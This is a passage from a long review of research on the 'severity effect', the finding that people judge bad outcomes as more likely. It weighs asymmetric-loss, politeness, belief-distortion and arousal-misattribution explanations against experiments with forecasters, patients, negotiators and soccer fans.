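The game in which a red counter could cost the player £5 is harder to explain away, because participants' estimates could not affect whether the money was lost. The first version found a severity effect, but the loss may not have felt real, because many players who had won moved to hand the £5 back and were surprised that they could keep it. In the rerun, Harris and colleagues hid the note in an envelope and told players in writing that it was theirs. They found no overall effect, but people who stood to lose their own £5 still gave higher estimates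 than people judging another player's chances of losing it. The evidence is mixed, but neither version gave players a precaution to take.

One way to save the cost explanation is to treat caution as a habit. In ordinary life people can usually do something about a serious danger, so they may get used to estimating on the high side and do it even when a story gives them no decision to make. This is plausible, but if the habit operates even when people have no control over the outcome, a severity effect in an uncontrollable situation no longer counts against the theory. The test that was supposed to separate it from its rivals then loses most of its value.

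### Powerful and powerless people

Studies can also look at how much control people feel they have. In the University College London doctoral thesis *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, De Molière (2015) examined whether social power changes the severity effect. Earlier research had linked power to a stronger sense of personal control, which should make people more sensitive to the consequences of a wrong estimate. It had also linked power to greater awareness of bodily signals, which might make people more likely to mistake arousal for a sign of likelihood. A larger severity effect among powerful people would therefore fit either explanation.

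Across four studies, powerful people gave higher probabilities to negative events, but powerless people did not. To find out why, de Molière varied whether the event was controllable and concluded that the results supported the asymmetric loss explanation. Separate experiments in the thesis found little support for arousal as an explanation.

This support is useful because it doesn't depend on the orchard or on a farmer's request for advice, but it is fairly indirect. Power has many effects, and de Molière's other experiments suggest that it can make people more sensitive to negative information generally. That alone might raise their estimates of how likely bad events are, so the results from varying controllability are the main evidence.

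The power studies also suggest that the effect depends on whether people feel they could do something, which a story's wording may not determine. One reader of the container story may think of warning the city, while another sees only a random accident. This could explain why a severity effect appeared with the container story and not with the bomber story, though the small samples in the bomber studies would explain it just as well.

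## How severity changes warnings and the reading of probability phrases

Weather forecasters know that people act on official warnings and that too weak a warning can lead to deaths, so we would expect them, more than most people, to add a safety margin to the probabilities they state. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) tested this with 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. The pilot study included 150 people from Indonesia and the Philippines, and the main study included 213 from those two countries, Malaysia and Vietnam.

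Participants read about possible impacts of heavy rain or, in the Malaysian version, river flooding. Each impact came with a likelihood range, such as 10–30% or 60–80%. Participants then issued a warning by clicking one cell of a grid developed by the World Meteorological Organization. Its four rows run from very low to high likelihood, and its four columns run from minimal to severe impact. Minor and severe impacts came with the same likelihoods, so severity should have affected only which column they chose.

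In the main study, forecasters also chose higher likelihood rows for severe impacts than for minor ones, with a partial eta squared of 17%. The orchard studies produced only 2% to 9%, but the figures aren't comparable because each forecaster judged both minor and severe impacts. The analysis could therefore remove the differences between cautious and relaxed forecasters, so a shift of the same size accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

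The effect also varied a lot between countries. It was strong in Vietnam and clear in Indonesia, but there was no reliable effect in Malaysia or the Philippines. The share of people whose rows were higher overall for severe impacts was 79% in Vietnam, 61% in Indonesia, 52% in Malaysia and 47% in the Philippines. One higher click was enough to put someone in this group, so inconsistent answers alone would put many people in it.

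Oddly, the pilot had found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the effect was missing in Malaysia and the Philippines in the main study because participants there answered in English, which was not their first language. But the Filipino participants in the pilot also answered in English. A likelier explanation for the Philippines is that the recruitment email for the main study mistakenly included the research questions, so participants may have known what the researchers were looking for. The Indonesians in the pilot distinguished less sharply between mild and severe impacts, which gave severity less chance to influence them. Neither explanation applies to the missing effect in Malaysia.

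In all four countries, forecasters who chose a more severe column also tended to choose a higher row. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between scenarios, because a single click gave both answers. A forecaster who found a scenario alarming for any reason could have clicked further up and to the right.

### Did the forecasters believe their warnings?

The forecasters were given the probability, whereas the people looking at the orchard grid had to estimate it. The simplest explanation of the forecasters' answers is therefore response bias: they accepted the stated 10–30% but chose a stronger warning so that people would take precautions.

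A changed belief is still possible, because a forecaster might suppose that the true chance of a severe flood was near the top of the 20-percentage-point range. Even an exact percentage can leave people with different impressions of the risk. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber (1999) in which people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta described the risk in stronger words than those who thought it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher number. The experiment varied the base rate rather than the severity.

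It also helps assess a rival explanation from Liefgreen and colleagues, based on severe impacts being rarer than minor ones. A forecaster might call a 40% chance "likely" when the usual figure is 20%, but "unlikely" when it is 60%. If people generally chose words this way, a 30% chance of malaria should have sounded more impressive in Honolulu, where malaria is less expected. The opposite happened, so rarity may well have lowered the rows for severe impacts.

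In most experiments on the severity effect, people can express alarm only by raising the probability. These forecasters could record severity in a separate column, yet many still raised the likelihood, which makes the result more striking. The cells are coloured from green to red, so a forecaster who wanted a more urgent colour sometimes had to raise the likelihood as well as the severity. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it wasn't a main cause.

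When asked directly, few forecasters endorsed raising the likelihood level of a warning because the impact was more severe. They saw a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood and had to choose a warning for a severe impact that was equally likely. In Vietnam 32% raised the likelihood level as well as the impact level, and in the other countries 17% to 19% did. How often forecasters said they would do this was almost unrelated to what they had done earlier (correlation 0.03).

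If the forecasters had been exaggerating deliberately for the public's benefit, more of them would presumably have defended it. Some may have been reluctant to admit it, since official guidelines treat likelihood and severity as independent. Liefgreen and colleagues also caution that they didn't design the materials to measure self-awareness. Even if the forecasters were unaware of exaggerating, their beliefs may not have changed. In the signal-detection experiments Weber relies on, people adjust to penalties without always noticing, and forecasters could acquire the same habit from years of issuing warnings.

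Earlier information about severity could also affect a later warning. In eight scenarios, forecasters issued one warning three days before an event and a second warning one day before it. The later information always described a high likelihood of a significant impact, but the earlier information had described either a minor or a severe impact. In Indonesia and Vietnam, forecasters chose a higher row for the final warning if the earlier information had described a severe impact. There was no reliable difference in Malaysia or the Philippines, and the effect across all four countries narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .073).

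This may be partly reasonable, because a storm that looked severe two days ago may still turn out worse than the latest forecast suggests. But that is a reason to choose a more severe column, not a higher likelihood.

### What people hear in "a slight chance"

The forecasters turned numbers into categories. Most research on the subject instead examines the numbers people assign to verbal probability expressions, such as "unlikely" or "a slight chance".

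*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), by Weber and Hilton, reports their work on "slight chance", in which a difference in base rates hid the effect of severity. In one of the experiments, as Patt and Schrag describe it, participants imagined a doctor using the same phrase about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and gave the number they thought the doctor had in mind. After participants learned that the conditions were equally common, their numbers rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

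The fall doesn't fit well with an explanation based on the consequences of errors, since underestimating the chance of cancer is the most dangerous mistake on the list. Perhaps participants didn't accept that skin cancer was as common as warts. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity could explain, so the phrases seem to have other associations too.

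Fischer and Jungermann (1996), in *Rarely occurring headaches and rarely occurring blindness*, studied words such as "rarely" in medical settings. Harris and Corner treat the result as contrary to the severity effect, while Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), cite it as a demonstration of the effect. Harris's objection to comparisons between different real events applies here, since blindness is both rarer and worse than headaches.

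Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, dealt with the problem by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. People who read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" gave the phrase a higher probability if the rise would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected it. The sea has the same chance of rising in both stories, so the base rate can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that severity itself affects how people read such phrases, though it doesn't show why.

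### The politeness explanation

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "You will possibly go deaf." The doctor may be unsure, or may be fairly sure and trying to break the news gently. A patient who suspects the doctor is softening the news should think deafness more likely than "possibly" normally implies.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert base their explanation of the severity effect on this inference. The explanation draws on the sociological idea of "face", meaning a person's public self-esteem. People often use words such as "possibly" to soften remarks that threaten someone's face. If somebody tells you that your bad breath is possibly the reason people avoid you, they probably aren't expressing doubt. In Youmans's (2001) analysis of American English, 39% of probability terms served this purpose. Worse diagnoses call for more tact, so listeners should more often suspect that a doctor is softening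 them.

To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% matched the probability the doctor had in mind. They then said which condition was worse, and whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or out of tact. The researchers excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse and 16 who didn't answer, leaving 810.

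On average, people thought the doctor's "possibly" best matched a probability of 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia. For deafness, 60% thought the doctor said "possibly" to be tactful, compared with 17% for insomnia. People who thought the doctor was being tactful gave much higher probabilities for both conditions.

| | Doctor seen as uncertain | Doctor seen as tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
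| Insomnia | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% | 67% |

To estimate how much of the gap this could explain, suppose listeners take "possibly" to mean 56% when they think the doctor is uncertain and 72% when they think the doctor is being tactful, whatever the condition. If 17% of listeners think the doctor is being tactful, the average is 0.83 × 56% + 0.17 × 72%, or about 59%. If 60% think so, it is about 66%. These are nearly the observed averages, even though the calculation gives severity no other influence. The 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain about both conditions also gave nearly identical numbers for the two.

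The order of the questions weakens this evidence. Participants chose between tact and uncertainty after giving their numbers, so someone who had given deafness a high number may have picked tact to justify it. Someone who had given both conditions the same number would have had little reason to choose different explanations. The experiment didn't assign anyone to a tactful or an uncertain doctor, so it can't show that the interpretation caused the numbers.

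Other studies support the general idea. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* describes work by Juanchich, Sirota and colleagues (2012) in which listeners who assumed that a speaker was polite or cautious thought the speaker had played down the probability of bad news. They therefore raised their estimates of that probability, whether the speaker had used words or numbers.

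If this explanation is right, the higher reading need not be a bias. The severity effect requires the evidence about likelihood to be the same, but "possibly" from a doctor who is breaking terrible news is different evidence from "possibly" in a remark about sleep. Any rise in the patient's credence would come from what they infer about the doctor, not from the bad outcome distorting their judgment. They will still overestimate the risk if they think the doctor was being tactful when the doctor was expressing doubt.

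### Costs and politeness make different predictions

The two explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about speakers. Speakers should describe severe outcomes in stronger terms if they want to avoid the more harmful mistake, but in weaker terms if they want to spare people's feelings. Both seem to happen. Liefgreen and colleagues note that earlier studies of one-to-one conversations found people using lower likelihood expressions for severe news, whereas the forecasters in their own study chose higher categories. Forecasters have less reason to soften a public flood warning because it doesn't embarrass anyone in particular.

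Explanations based on politeness and on the consequences of a mistake both predict that listeners will take a probability phrase to mean a higher probability when a doctor delivers a grave diagnosis, so medical conversations are a poor place to compare them. When the speaker has no reason to be tactful, politeness should have no effect, but the consequences of a mistake still could. Harris and Corner's island scenario is one such case, since a statement about the sea isn't a personal remark about the reader. The orchard scenario is even clearer, because people read the probability from a picture rather than from words someone had chosen.

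In a third case, the forecasters issued their own warnings, then saw completed grids and estimated the percentage that each warning implied. They gave higher percentages when the warning was for a more severe impact, even within the same likelihood row (partial eta squared was 35%). Again this varied by country, with no effect in the Philippines. There is little reason to read a tick on an official grid as a tactful understatement. If anything, forecasters who had just inflated their own warnings had reason to suspect exaggeration and adjust their estimates downwards.

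Politeness explains the severity effect better than the harm of underestimating does when news is embarrassing but not dangerous. In earlier work, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that people took "possibly" and "probably" to mean higher probabilities in criticisms and impositions than in harmless statements. Underestimating the chance that a colleague dislikes your essay rarely does much damage, so avoiding that harm explains little of the difference.

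An incurable disease would better distinguish the politeness explanation from the cost explanation. A doctor would have good reason to break the news gently, so the politeness explanation predicts a high reading. If the patient could do nothing with the information, the cost explanation predicts no increase. The deafness story can't distinguish the two because it leaves out whether early treatment would help.

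Some listeners instead read a probability phrase as meaning a lower probability when the event is more severe. Patt and Schrag gave each of 152 science students at Boston University one of four questions. Those playing a television forecaster had to describe a 10% chance of either a devastating hurricane or light snow, and they chose stronger words for the hurricane. Those playing the audience heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and they gave the hurricane a lower probability than the snow. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

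Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate severe risks and listeners correct for it. This worried them because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given each of its probability terms a fixed numerical range. If the panel's writers stopped exaggerating but readers kept correcting, readers would underestimate the probability of the worst outcomes. However, the study compared hurricanes with snow flurries, which differ in other ways besides severity, including how common the students thought they were. Harris and Corner used the same phrase with a single event and found that people read it as a higher probability when the event was severe, so the apparent correction may have come from base rates.

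### Passing a probability from person to person

If speakers inflate the probability of a severe outcome and listeners inflate it again, the probability should rise each time someone passes it on. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024) tested this in four studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*. One person turned a phrase into a number, the next turned that number into a phrase, and so on through five to seven stages.

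The probabilities rose for severe events, but they also rose for events that weren't severe and for good ones. The researchers ruled out some other explanations and suggest that talking about an event draws attention to the possibility that it will happen. So a rise in a risk's stated probability as people repeat it shows a severity effect only if it is larger than the rise for a milder event that started at the same probability.

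## Whether severity changes the internal estimate

The cost explanation could apply to what people say or to what they believe. A forecaster who expects more blame for a missed flood than for a false alarm can state a higher probability than they believe. But in a part of the thesis called "Locating the Effect", Harris suggests that when one error has worse consequences than the other, people's credence itself changes without their noticing.

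The gathering of evidence was easy to rule out, because the poison group's answers were less accurate on two of the three grids. (On the third, with over 90% bad trees, people tended to answer too low, so inflation and extra care would have looked the same.)

It is much harder to tell whether severity changes people's internal estimate or only the estimate they report. Harris admits that nobody had tested whether people are aware of the bias, so the case for an unconscious change is indirect.

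### Harris's case for an unconscious change

Some participants contacted Harris after the experiments and asked only how accurate they had been. This suggests that they had been trying to get the right answer. But only the curious would have got in touch, and someone who had added a few points to their estimate to be safe might also want to know the true figure.

Harris also points to the patients in Weber and Hilton's scenarios, who took a doctor's "slight chance" to mean a higher probability when the disease was worse. People would have little reason to exaggerate their own risk on purpose when the doctor is imaginary. That seems right, but the politeness explanation also implies that they believed the risk was higher, and it gives no role to the consequences of error.

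Another argument comes from the used-car experiments by Birnbaum and colleagues, where the formulas that best fit people's valuations are so complicated that Harris doubts anyone could apply them consciously. However, a simple intention can produce answers that take a complicated formula to describe. In Weber's Volvo example, a buyer who thinks "my two advisers disagree, so I'd better go a bit lower" is doing roughly what the formula describes.

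An unconscious bias could also be just a habit of reporting, as it could for the weather forecasters. A mechanic who always adds a day to repair quotes may no longer notice doing it, but would still be surprised if a job took the extra day. Harris's arguments make deliberate exaggeration less likely, but they provide little evidence about an automatic habit of reporting high estimates.

### Negotiators who believed their own optimism

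A bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese (1999), which Harris describes, is better evidence because it gave people no obvious reason to misreport. Pairs of participants haggled over a used truck. Buyers were told to pay less than $15,500, and sellers were told to get more than $13,500. During the negotiation, each participant wrote down an estimate of the other's limit.

These estimates were optimistic, meaning that players overestimated how much their opponents could concede. This was probably less costly than being pessimistic, because a buyer who is too hopeful can still back down, while one who wrongly thinks the seller can't go any lower will stop pushing and overpay. Optimistic players reached more profitable deals and were no more likely to end up without one.

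Opponents never saw the estimates, so the players weren't bluffing. When both sides revealed their limits at the end, a number of optimists stuck to their own figures and concluded that their opponents were lying. It is hard to see why they would do that if they had never believed what they wrote. (Suspecting a lie isn't absurd after a negotiation, of course, and some may just have disliked being wrong.)

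The experiment is good evidence that people with something at stake can come to believe a biased estimate, but weaker evidence that the consequences of error caused the bias. A buyer also wants the seller's limit to be low, so wishful thinking and asymmetric loss both predict that the buyer will underestimate it. In the orchard, wishful thinking would lead anyone who cares about the farmer's daughter to underestimate the number of poisoned apples, while asymmetric loss would lead them to overestimate it.

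### Hedges and hopeful guesses

There is also evidence that people's answers can change while their credence stays the same. In an experiment by Slovic (1966), some participants hedged by shifting their answers towards the bag that would lose them money. Football fans do something similar when they bet against their own team so that they win something if it loses. They can do this without thinking defeat any more likely. Someone who gives a high probability to a loss can also have the consolation of being right if it happens.

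The most detailed evidence is about guesses and comes from *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010), which reports five experiments on why people tend to predict the card they want. In the first, 15 students predicted draws from 30 decks of ten cards. Each deck had two kinds of card, and drawing one kind would win the student $1, lose $1 or have no effect, depending on the deck. Students also earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. They predicted that kind 69% of the time when it would win them $1, 50% when it had no effect and 38% when it would lose them $1.

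In the fourth experiment, some students again chose between the two cards while others moved a slider between "definitely" one card and "definitely" the other. Among those who had to choose, the winning card got 72% of the predictions and the losing card got 38%. On the slider, the averages were 53% and 48%. This difference was not quite statistically significant, but it could still be real, since only 46 students were split between the two conditions.

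Windschitl and colleagues conclude that people usually judge the odds realistically but guess the outcome they want when they feel that any answer would be arbitrary. Consistent with this, students showed no reliable bias on trivia questions they knew a little about, such as whether a lion or a blue whale is louder. When asked which of two unfamiliar names belonged to the inventor of the lava lamp, they favoured the answer that would pay them. They mostly said 50% when later asked for probabilities, with no sign of bias.

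In the last experiment, the same people gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" about each draw. Only the hunches were optimistic. So the same person can give a biased answer and an unbiased one within seconds, which would be hard to explain if desire had changed a single underlying credence.

A later series of studies by Park, Windschitl and colleagues, *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, shows that a small change in the question can affect how often people give the answer they hope for. In one study, students watched a video of a close basketball game that was stopped with ten seconds left. Each student had a randomly assigned team and would get a candy bar if it won. When asked which team would win, 75% named their own. Only 49% did when asked which team was more likely to win, although both questions offered the same two answers.

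People seem to hear these as different questions. In a separate study, participants thought a coworker who asked who would win was asking more for a hunch than one who asked who was more likely to win.

But likelihood questions don't remove the bias completely. In another study, Park and colleagues used an obstacle race in which one runner held a steady lead. When asked who was more likely to win, 44% of the students assigned to the trailing runner picked him, compared with 15% of those assigned to the leader. This gap of 29 percentage points was smaller than the 65-point gap when the question was simply who would win, but it suggests that desire can affect how people judge the evidence.

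These experiments show that a large bias in what people say can exist alongside a small one, or none, in how likely they think an outcome is. They don't show that the severity effect is a response bias. The guesses lean towards good outcomes, while the severity effect raises the estimates people give for bad ones, and the orchard studies asked for percentages, which are less open to hopeful guessing.

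### A model in which the belief itself moves

Economists have also written down what it would mean for the stakes to change a belief. Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, starts from the probabilities that the evidence alone would support and then shifts them according to how good or bad each event would be. For two events A and B with payoffs a and b, the rule is

ln(believed odds of B against A) = ln(odds from the evidence) + ψ(b − a).

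The number ψ is zero for someone whose beliefs depend only on evidence, positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist. Mayraz thinks most people are optimists, so the model allows for a severity effect but doesn't predict one for the typical person.

Now let B be a disaster with payoff −L and let A be its absence, with payoff zero. Write p for the probability that the evidence supports and q for the resulting credence. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

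q/(1 − q) = k × p/(1 − p), where k = e^(−ψL).

For a pessimist, k is greater than 1. The formula is the same as the one for the loss-adjusted report when misses count k times as heavily as false alarms. If the evidence supports 5% and k is 3, a pessimist in Mayraz's model and a cautious forecaster both report 13.6%, but the pessimist believes that figure while the forecaster believes 5%.

Asking both of them about more events wouldn't tell them apart, because both will say 75% if the evidence supports 50% and about 96% if it supports 90%. Changing the severity doesn't help much either. In Mayraz's model, doubling L squares k, so the 13.6% becomes 32%. But the penalty for a miss could grow in the same way, and ruling that out requires measuring the penalty separately. Stated probabilities alone therefore can't show whether the stakes changed the belief or only the report.

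In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) uses a similar form, multiplying each state's probability by a weight that rises with its payoff and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Since better states always get more weight, this version covers only optimism. In Qiao's paid experiment, participants were given two competing accounts of what two urns contained. They then saw a coloured ball and estimated the chance that it came from Urn X rather than Urn Y. When Urn X paid more, the average estimate for it rose by 1.7 percentage points.

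Most participants weighed both accounts, and their estimates rose by only half a point. About 17% seemed to adopt whichever account best fitted the ball and ignore the other, and their estimates rose by 8.4 points. Qiao explains that a slight preference can make someone like this switch accounts, which changes their belief abruptly. A general habit of adjusting the reported number would more naturally have affected both groups, so the result is some evidence that the stakes changed how people interpreted the ball. However, the shift was towards the outcome people wanted, and Qiao didn't study disasters.

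### What could separate belief from report

The two explanations predict different choices. The orchard participant who says 20% for poisoned apples but would have said 15% for sour ones could be offered a choice between two bets with the same £10 prize. One pays if the daughter picks a bad apple, and the other pays if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which 17 of the 100 balls are red. The participant should choose the apple if severity raised their belief to 20%, but the urn if they still believe 15% and severity changed only their answer.

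The side bet works as a test because the prize is the same whether the apples are sour or deadly. The price someone will pay for insurance is a worse test, because protection against a greater harm is worth more even if the credence hasn't changed. The side bet is still imperfect, since some people wouldn't want to profit from a child's death, and someone who faces a real loss, like the football fan, may choose the bet that pays out if the loss occurs.

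Private choices can also reveal a distorted belief. Mayraz gives the example of a pessimist deciding whether to go on a picnic. Suppose the picnic is worth 10 if it stays dry and −10 if it rains, staying at home is worth 0, and the evidence supports a 40% chance of rain. The picnic then has an expected value of 2, so it is worth going. But once the pessimist plans to go, rain matters to them. If this triples the odds they assign to rain, they believe the chance of rain is 67%, and the picnic's expected value falls to about −3. They then decide to stay at home, where rain no longer matters and the picnic looks like a good idea again. Someone who only exaggerates the chance of rain in conversation would still go on the picnic.

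Related estimates can also help distinguish belief distortion from response bias. The orchard had 2,236 trees, so a participant who believes 20% are bad should estimate about 447 bad trees, and one who believes 15% are bad should estimate about 335. If the poison story raises the stated chance of picking a bad apple but not the estimated number of bad trees, response bias is the more natural explanation, though not a certain one, because people can hold inconsistent beliefs.

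Researchers could also change the audience by asking the weather forecasters who raised the likelihood level for severe impacts to make a second, private entry that counts only towards their accuracy record. The inflation should disappear from the private entry if it was a margin of safety meant for the public, but remain if it came from a distorted belief. It might also remain out of habit, so this test is more informative when the inflation disappears than when it persists.

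### Paid experiments with shocks and losses

The experiments by Engelmann and colleagues come closest to testing whether dread changes a credence, because participants earned money for correct judgments about something they feared. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock, which the experimenters had adjusted to each person's pain threshold. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, so their best strategy was to report what they saw.

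Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns but 68.6% of the threatening ones. The experimenters varied which tilt was dangerous, so a general tendency to see one tilt more easily can't explain the gap. In three further experiments, the threat was a loss of money instead of a shock, and the gaps were roughly 4, 8 and 17 percentage points. In one of these, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

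Hopeful guessing, as in the predictions about cards, can't fully explain the gap. It could explain why the gap was larger when the patterns were harder to read, since people would guess more often when they couldn't tell. But in the shock experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, under a payment rule designed to make honesty the best policy. Someone who was only guessing should have said 50%, which counts as neutral whichever tilt they chose. Confidence instead moved in the same direction as the choices and by a similar amount.

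Hedging doesn't explain the result either. It would lead participants who were unsure to say they had seen the loss pattern, but people leaned towards saying they hadn't. Saying they had seen it would be the hedge because, if they were right, the bonus for a correct answer would help make up for the loss.

Engelmann and colleagues also raised the bonus for accuracy, by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments this had no detectable effect on the bias. In the dot task, where extra effort helped, the higher bonus reduced the bias among people who worked harder and became more accurate. If participants had privately known the right answer but preferred to give a comforting one, more of them should have given the right answer when offered £10. The experiments are therefore fairly strong evidence of belief distortion, but in the opposite direction from the severity effect.

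The gaps can make the distortion look larger than it is, because they compare performance on two kinds of pattern. In the shock experiment, threat lowered the average credence in having seen the dangerous pattern to 48.6%, which is 1.4 percentage points below the true rate of 50%.

Comparing large and small losses is closer to the severity effect than comparing a threat with no threat. In the second experiment, each loss was either 10p or £5. The larger loss made people more anxious, with an average rating of 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.39. It also increased wishful thinking, measured by the gap between safe and threatening patterns, by about 2.7 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. The standard error in the published regression implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6.4 points more wishful thinking to 0.9 points less. So making the loss 50 times as large made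 people at most slightly more pessimistic.

In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the money as either a loss or a gain. Participants again showed wishful thinking about losses, but they were pessimistic about gains. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on how the same kind of stake is described, so dread doesn't simply exaggerate a general optimism.

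These results count against the idea that dread by itself raises the credence in a feared event. They don't refute Harris, who thinks that it rises only when underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it. Nobody in these experiments could avoid a shock or a loss by expecting it, so missing the danger did no more harm than a false alarm. A test of Harris's view would need to give participants a way to protect themselves, such as paying a small fee to cancel a possible shock, and then ask them a separate paid question about which pattern they had seen. If the option of protection raised their credence in the dangerous pattern, that would support Harris's view in a way the orchard studies couldn't.

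## Whether arousal is mistaken for likelihood

Vosgerau's explanation of the severity effect is that people get worked up about things that matter to them and mistake that arousal for a sign of likelihood. This explanation doesn't depend on the harm that a wrong estimate might do. For example, a woman waiting for a biopsy result would have a racing heart and sweaty palms because so much is at stake. She would overlook where the feeling came from and take it as a sign that the lump is probably cancerous. A stranger with the same information but no stake in the result would feel calm and give a lower estimate.

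Arousal would be easy to mistake for likelihood, because the two often do go together. A student is usually calmer a month before an exam than outside the exam room, and a passenger's pulse jumps when the plane suddenly drops. Someone who has learned to treat a racing heart as a sign that something is about to happen may do so even when it is racing only because the outcome matters.

Vosgerau argues that people judge both desirable and undesirable events to be more likely than similar neutral ones, and calls this the stake-likelihood effect. The stake-likelihood hypothesis can explain the severity effect only if worse outcomes cause more arousal. That is a reasonable assumption when comparing a fatal apple with a sour one, but it is less obvious for the largest disasters, since the thought of a million deaths may not cause more arousal than the thought of a thousand.

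### Why good outcomes should seem more likely too

A racing heart before a penalty kick feels much the same whether a fan hopes for a goal or dreads one. If people use arousal as a sign of likelihood, arousal should raise their estimate for whichever outcome they are thinking about. Vosgerau therefore expects people to be too optimistic when they focus on success and too pessimistic when they focus on failure.

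Suppose two evenly matched teams are about to play a final that can't end in a draw, and excitement adds five percentage points to a fan's estimate. Fans asked to estimate the chance that their team will win should say 55% on average, and so should other fans of the same team asked about the chance that it will lose. The two averages then add up to 110%. Wishful thinking would give 55% for a win and 45% for a loss, and pessimism would give the reverse. Average estimates for two opposite outcomes can add up to more than 100% for other reasons, so researchers should compare the fans with people who don't care who wins.

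The same method would work in the orchard experiments, which asked only about bad apples. If the question were how likely the farmer's daughter is to pick a good apple, and people mistake arousal for likelihood, those who read about poison should give a higher answer than those who read about sour apples. If asymmetric loss explains the effect, they should give a lower answer, because overestimating the chance of a good apple would then be the dangerous mistake.

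Control plays no part in any of this, since a fan in the stands is excited without being able to affect the match.

### Arousal is different from fear

The stake-likelihood hypothesis differs from the familiar idea that frightened people expect the worst. The hypothesis is about arousal, meaning how worked up the body is, which can also be high in someone who has just won the lottery. Fear is a kind of arousal, but it is also unpleasant and concerns a threat, and either feature could make people pessimistic without any mistake about where the feeling came from.

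*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews many studies in which a feeling's effect depends on whether it is pleasant. People in good moods tend to make optimistic judgments and people in bad moods pessimistic ones. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky, people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for various causes of death, including floods and disease, than people who had read happy ones. Sadness isn't an especially aroused state, so arousal is unlikely to explain that result. Unpleasant feelings also differ in their effects. Raghunathan and Pham found that anxiety made people prefer options with low risk and low reward, while sadness made them prefer options with high risk and high reward.

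The explanations therefore make different predictions about what a stake should do to an estimate:

| What people estimate | Arousal misattribution | Fear or bad mood | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad outcome that nobody can do anything about | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Chance of a good outcome | Higher | Lower | Depends on which error does more harm |
| Chance of escaping a bad outcome that somebody could still prevent | Higher | Lower | Lower |

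If researchers ask people only about the chance of something bad, they can't tell the arousal explanation from the fear explanation, since both predict higher estimates. To tell them apart, researchers have to include good outcomes or show that people have mistaken the source of their feelings.

A test of misattribution has to change what people believe caused a feeling without changing the feeling. Suppose everyone in an experiment drinks strong coffee before judging a risk, but only half of them learn that it contains caffeine. Both groups' hearts should beat equally fast. If people mistake arousal for likelihood, the uninformed group should give higher estimates, because the informed group can attribute their arousal to the coffee. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research by Schwarz and Clore in which feelings lost some or all of their influence on a judgment once people attributed them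 to an irrelevant source. That result concerns feelings in general, but it is the main reason to take Vosgerau's mechanism seriously.

### What Vosgerau found

In the first of Vosgerau's four studies, arousal raised people's likelihood judgments. This alone wouldn't explain the severity effect, because arousal might matter when an experimenter produces it but not when it comes from having a stake in the outcome. Study 2 tested this kind of arousal and traced higher likelihood judgments to its misattribution. In Study 3, people misattributed arousal for both desirable and undesirable events, a pattern that fear can't explain.

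Study 4 tested the idea outside the laboratory and found both optimism and pessimism in soccer fans' likelihood judgments. Fans care much more about a match than most participants care about an experimenter's prize, so a match is a good place to look for an effect of stakes. But researchers can't randomly assign people to love a team. Devoted fans also know more about the players, read different newspapers and talk mostly to other fans, and any of these could affect their estimates.

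Vosgerau concludes that wishful thinking may be less common than psychologists had believed, and that people may be pessimistic as often as they are optimistic. On this view, researchers who ask people how likely they are to succeed will find optimism partly because the question makes people think about success. This warning is useful even if arousal is not the cause.

Together, the studies cover every step from the stake to the estimate. If their findings were reliable, they would be evidence of belief distortion, but they would not show that mistaking arousal for likelihood produced the small differences in the orchard experiments, where participants were reading about a stranger's child.

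### The replications failed

De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, tried to replicate the effect and could not. A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. If only the conceptual replications had failed, Vosgerau could easily reply that the new procedure didn't arouse people or revealed the source of their arousal. That reply is harder to make about a procedure copied from the original.

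They also combined the evidence in a Bayesian meta-analysis, which supported the hypothesis of no effect. This is more informative than a series of statistically non-significant results, which may only mean that the studies were too small. A Bayesian analysis compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so it can provide evidence that there is no effect. The strength of that evidence depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed, because data that rule out a large effect may still be compatible with a tiny one.

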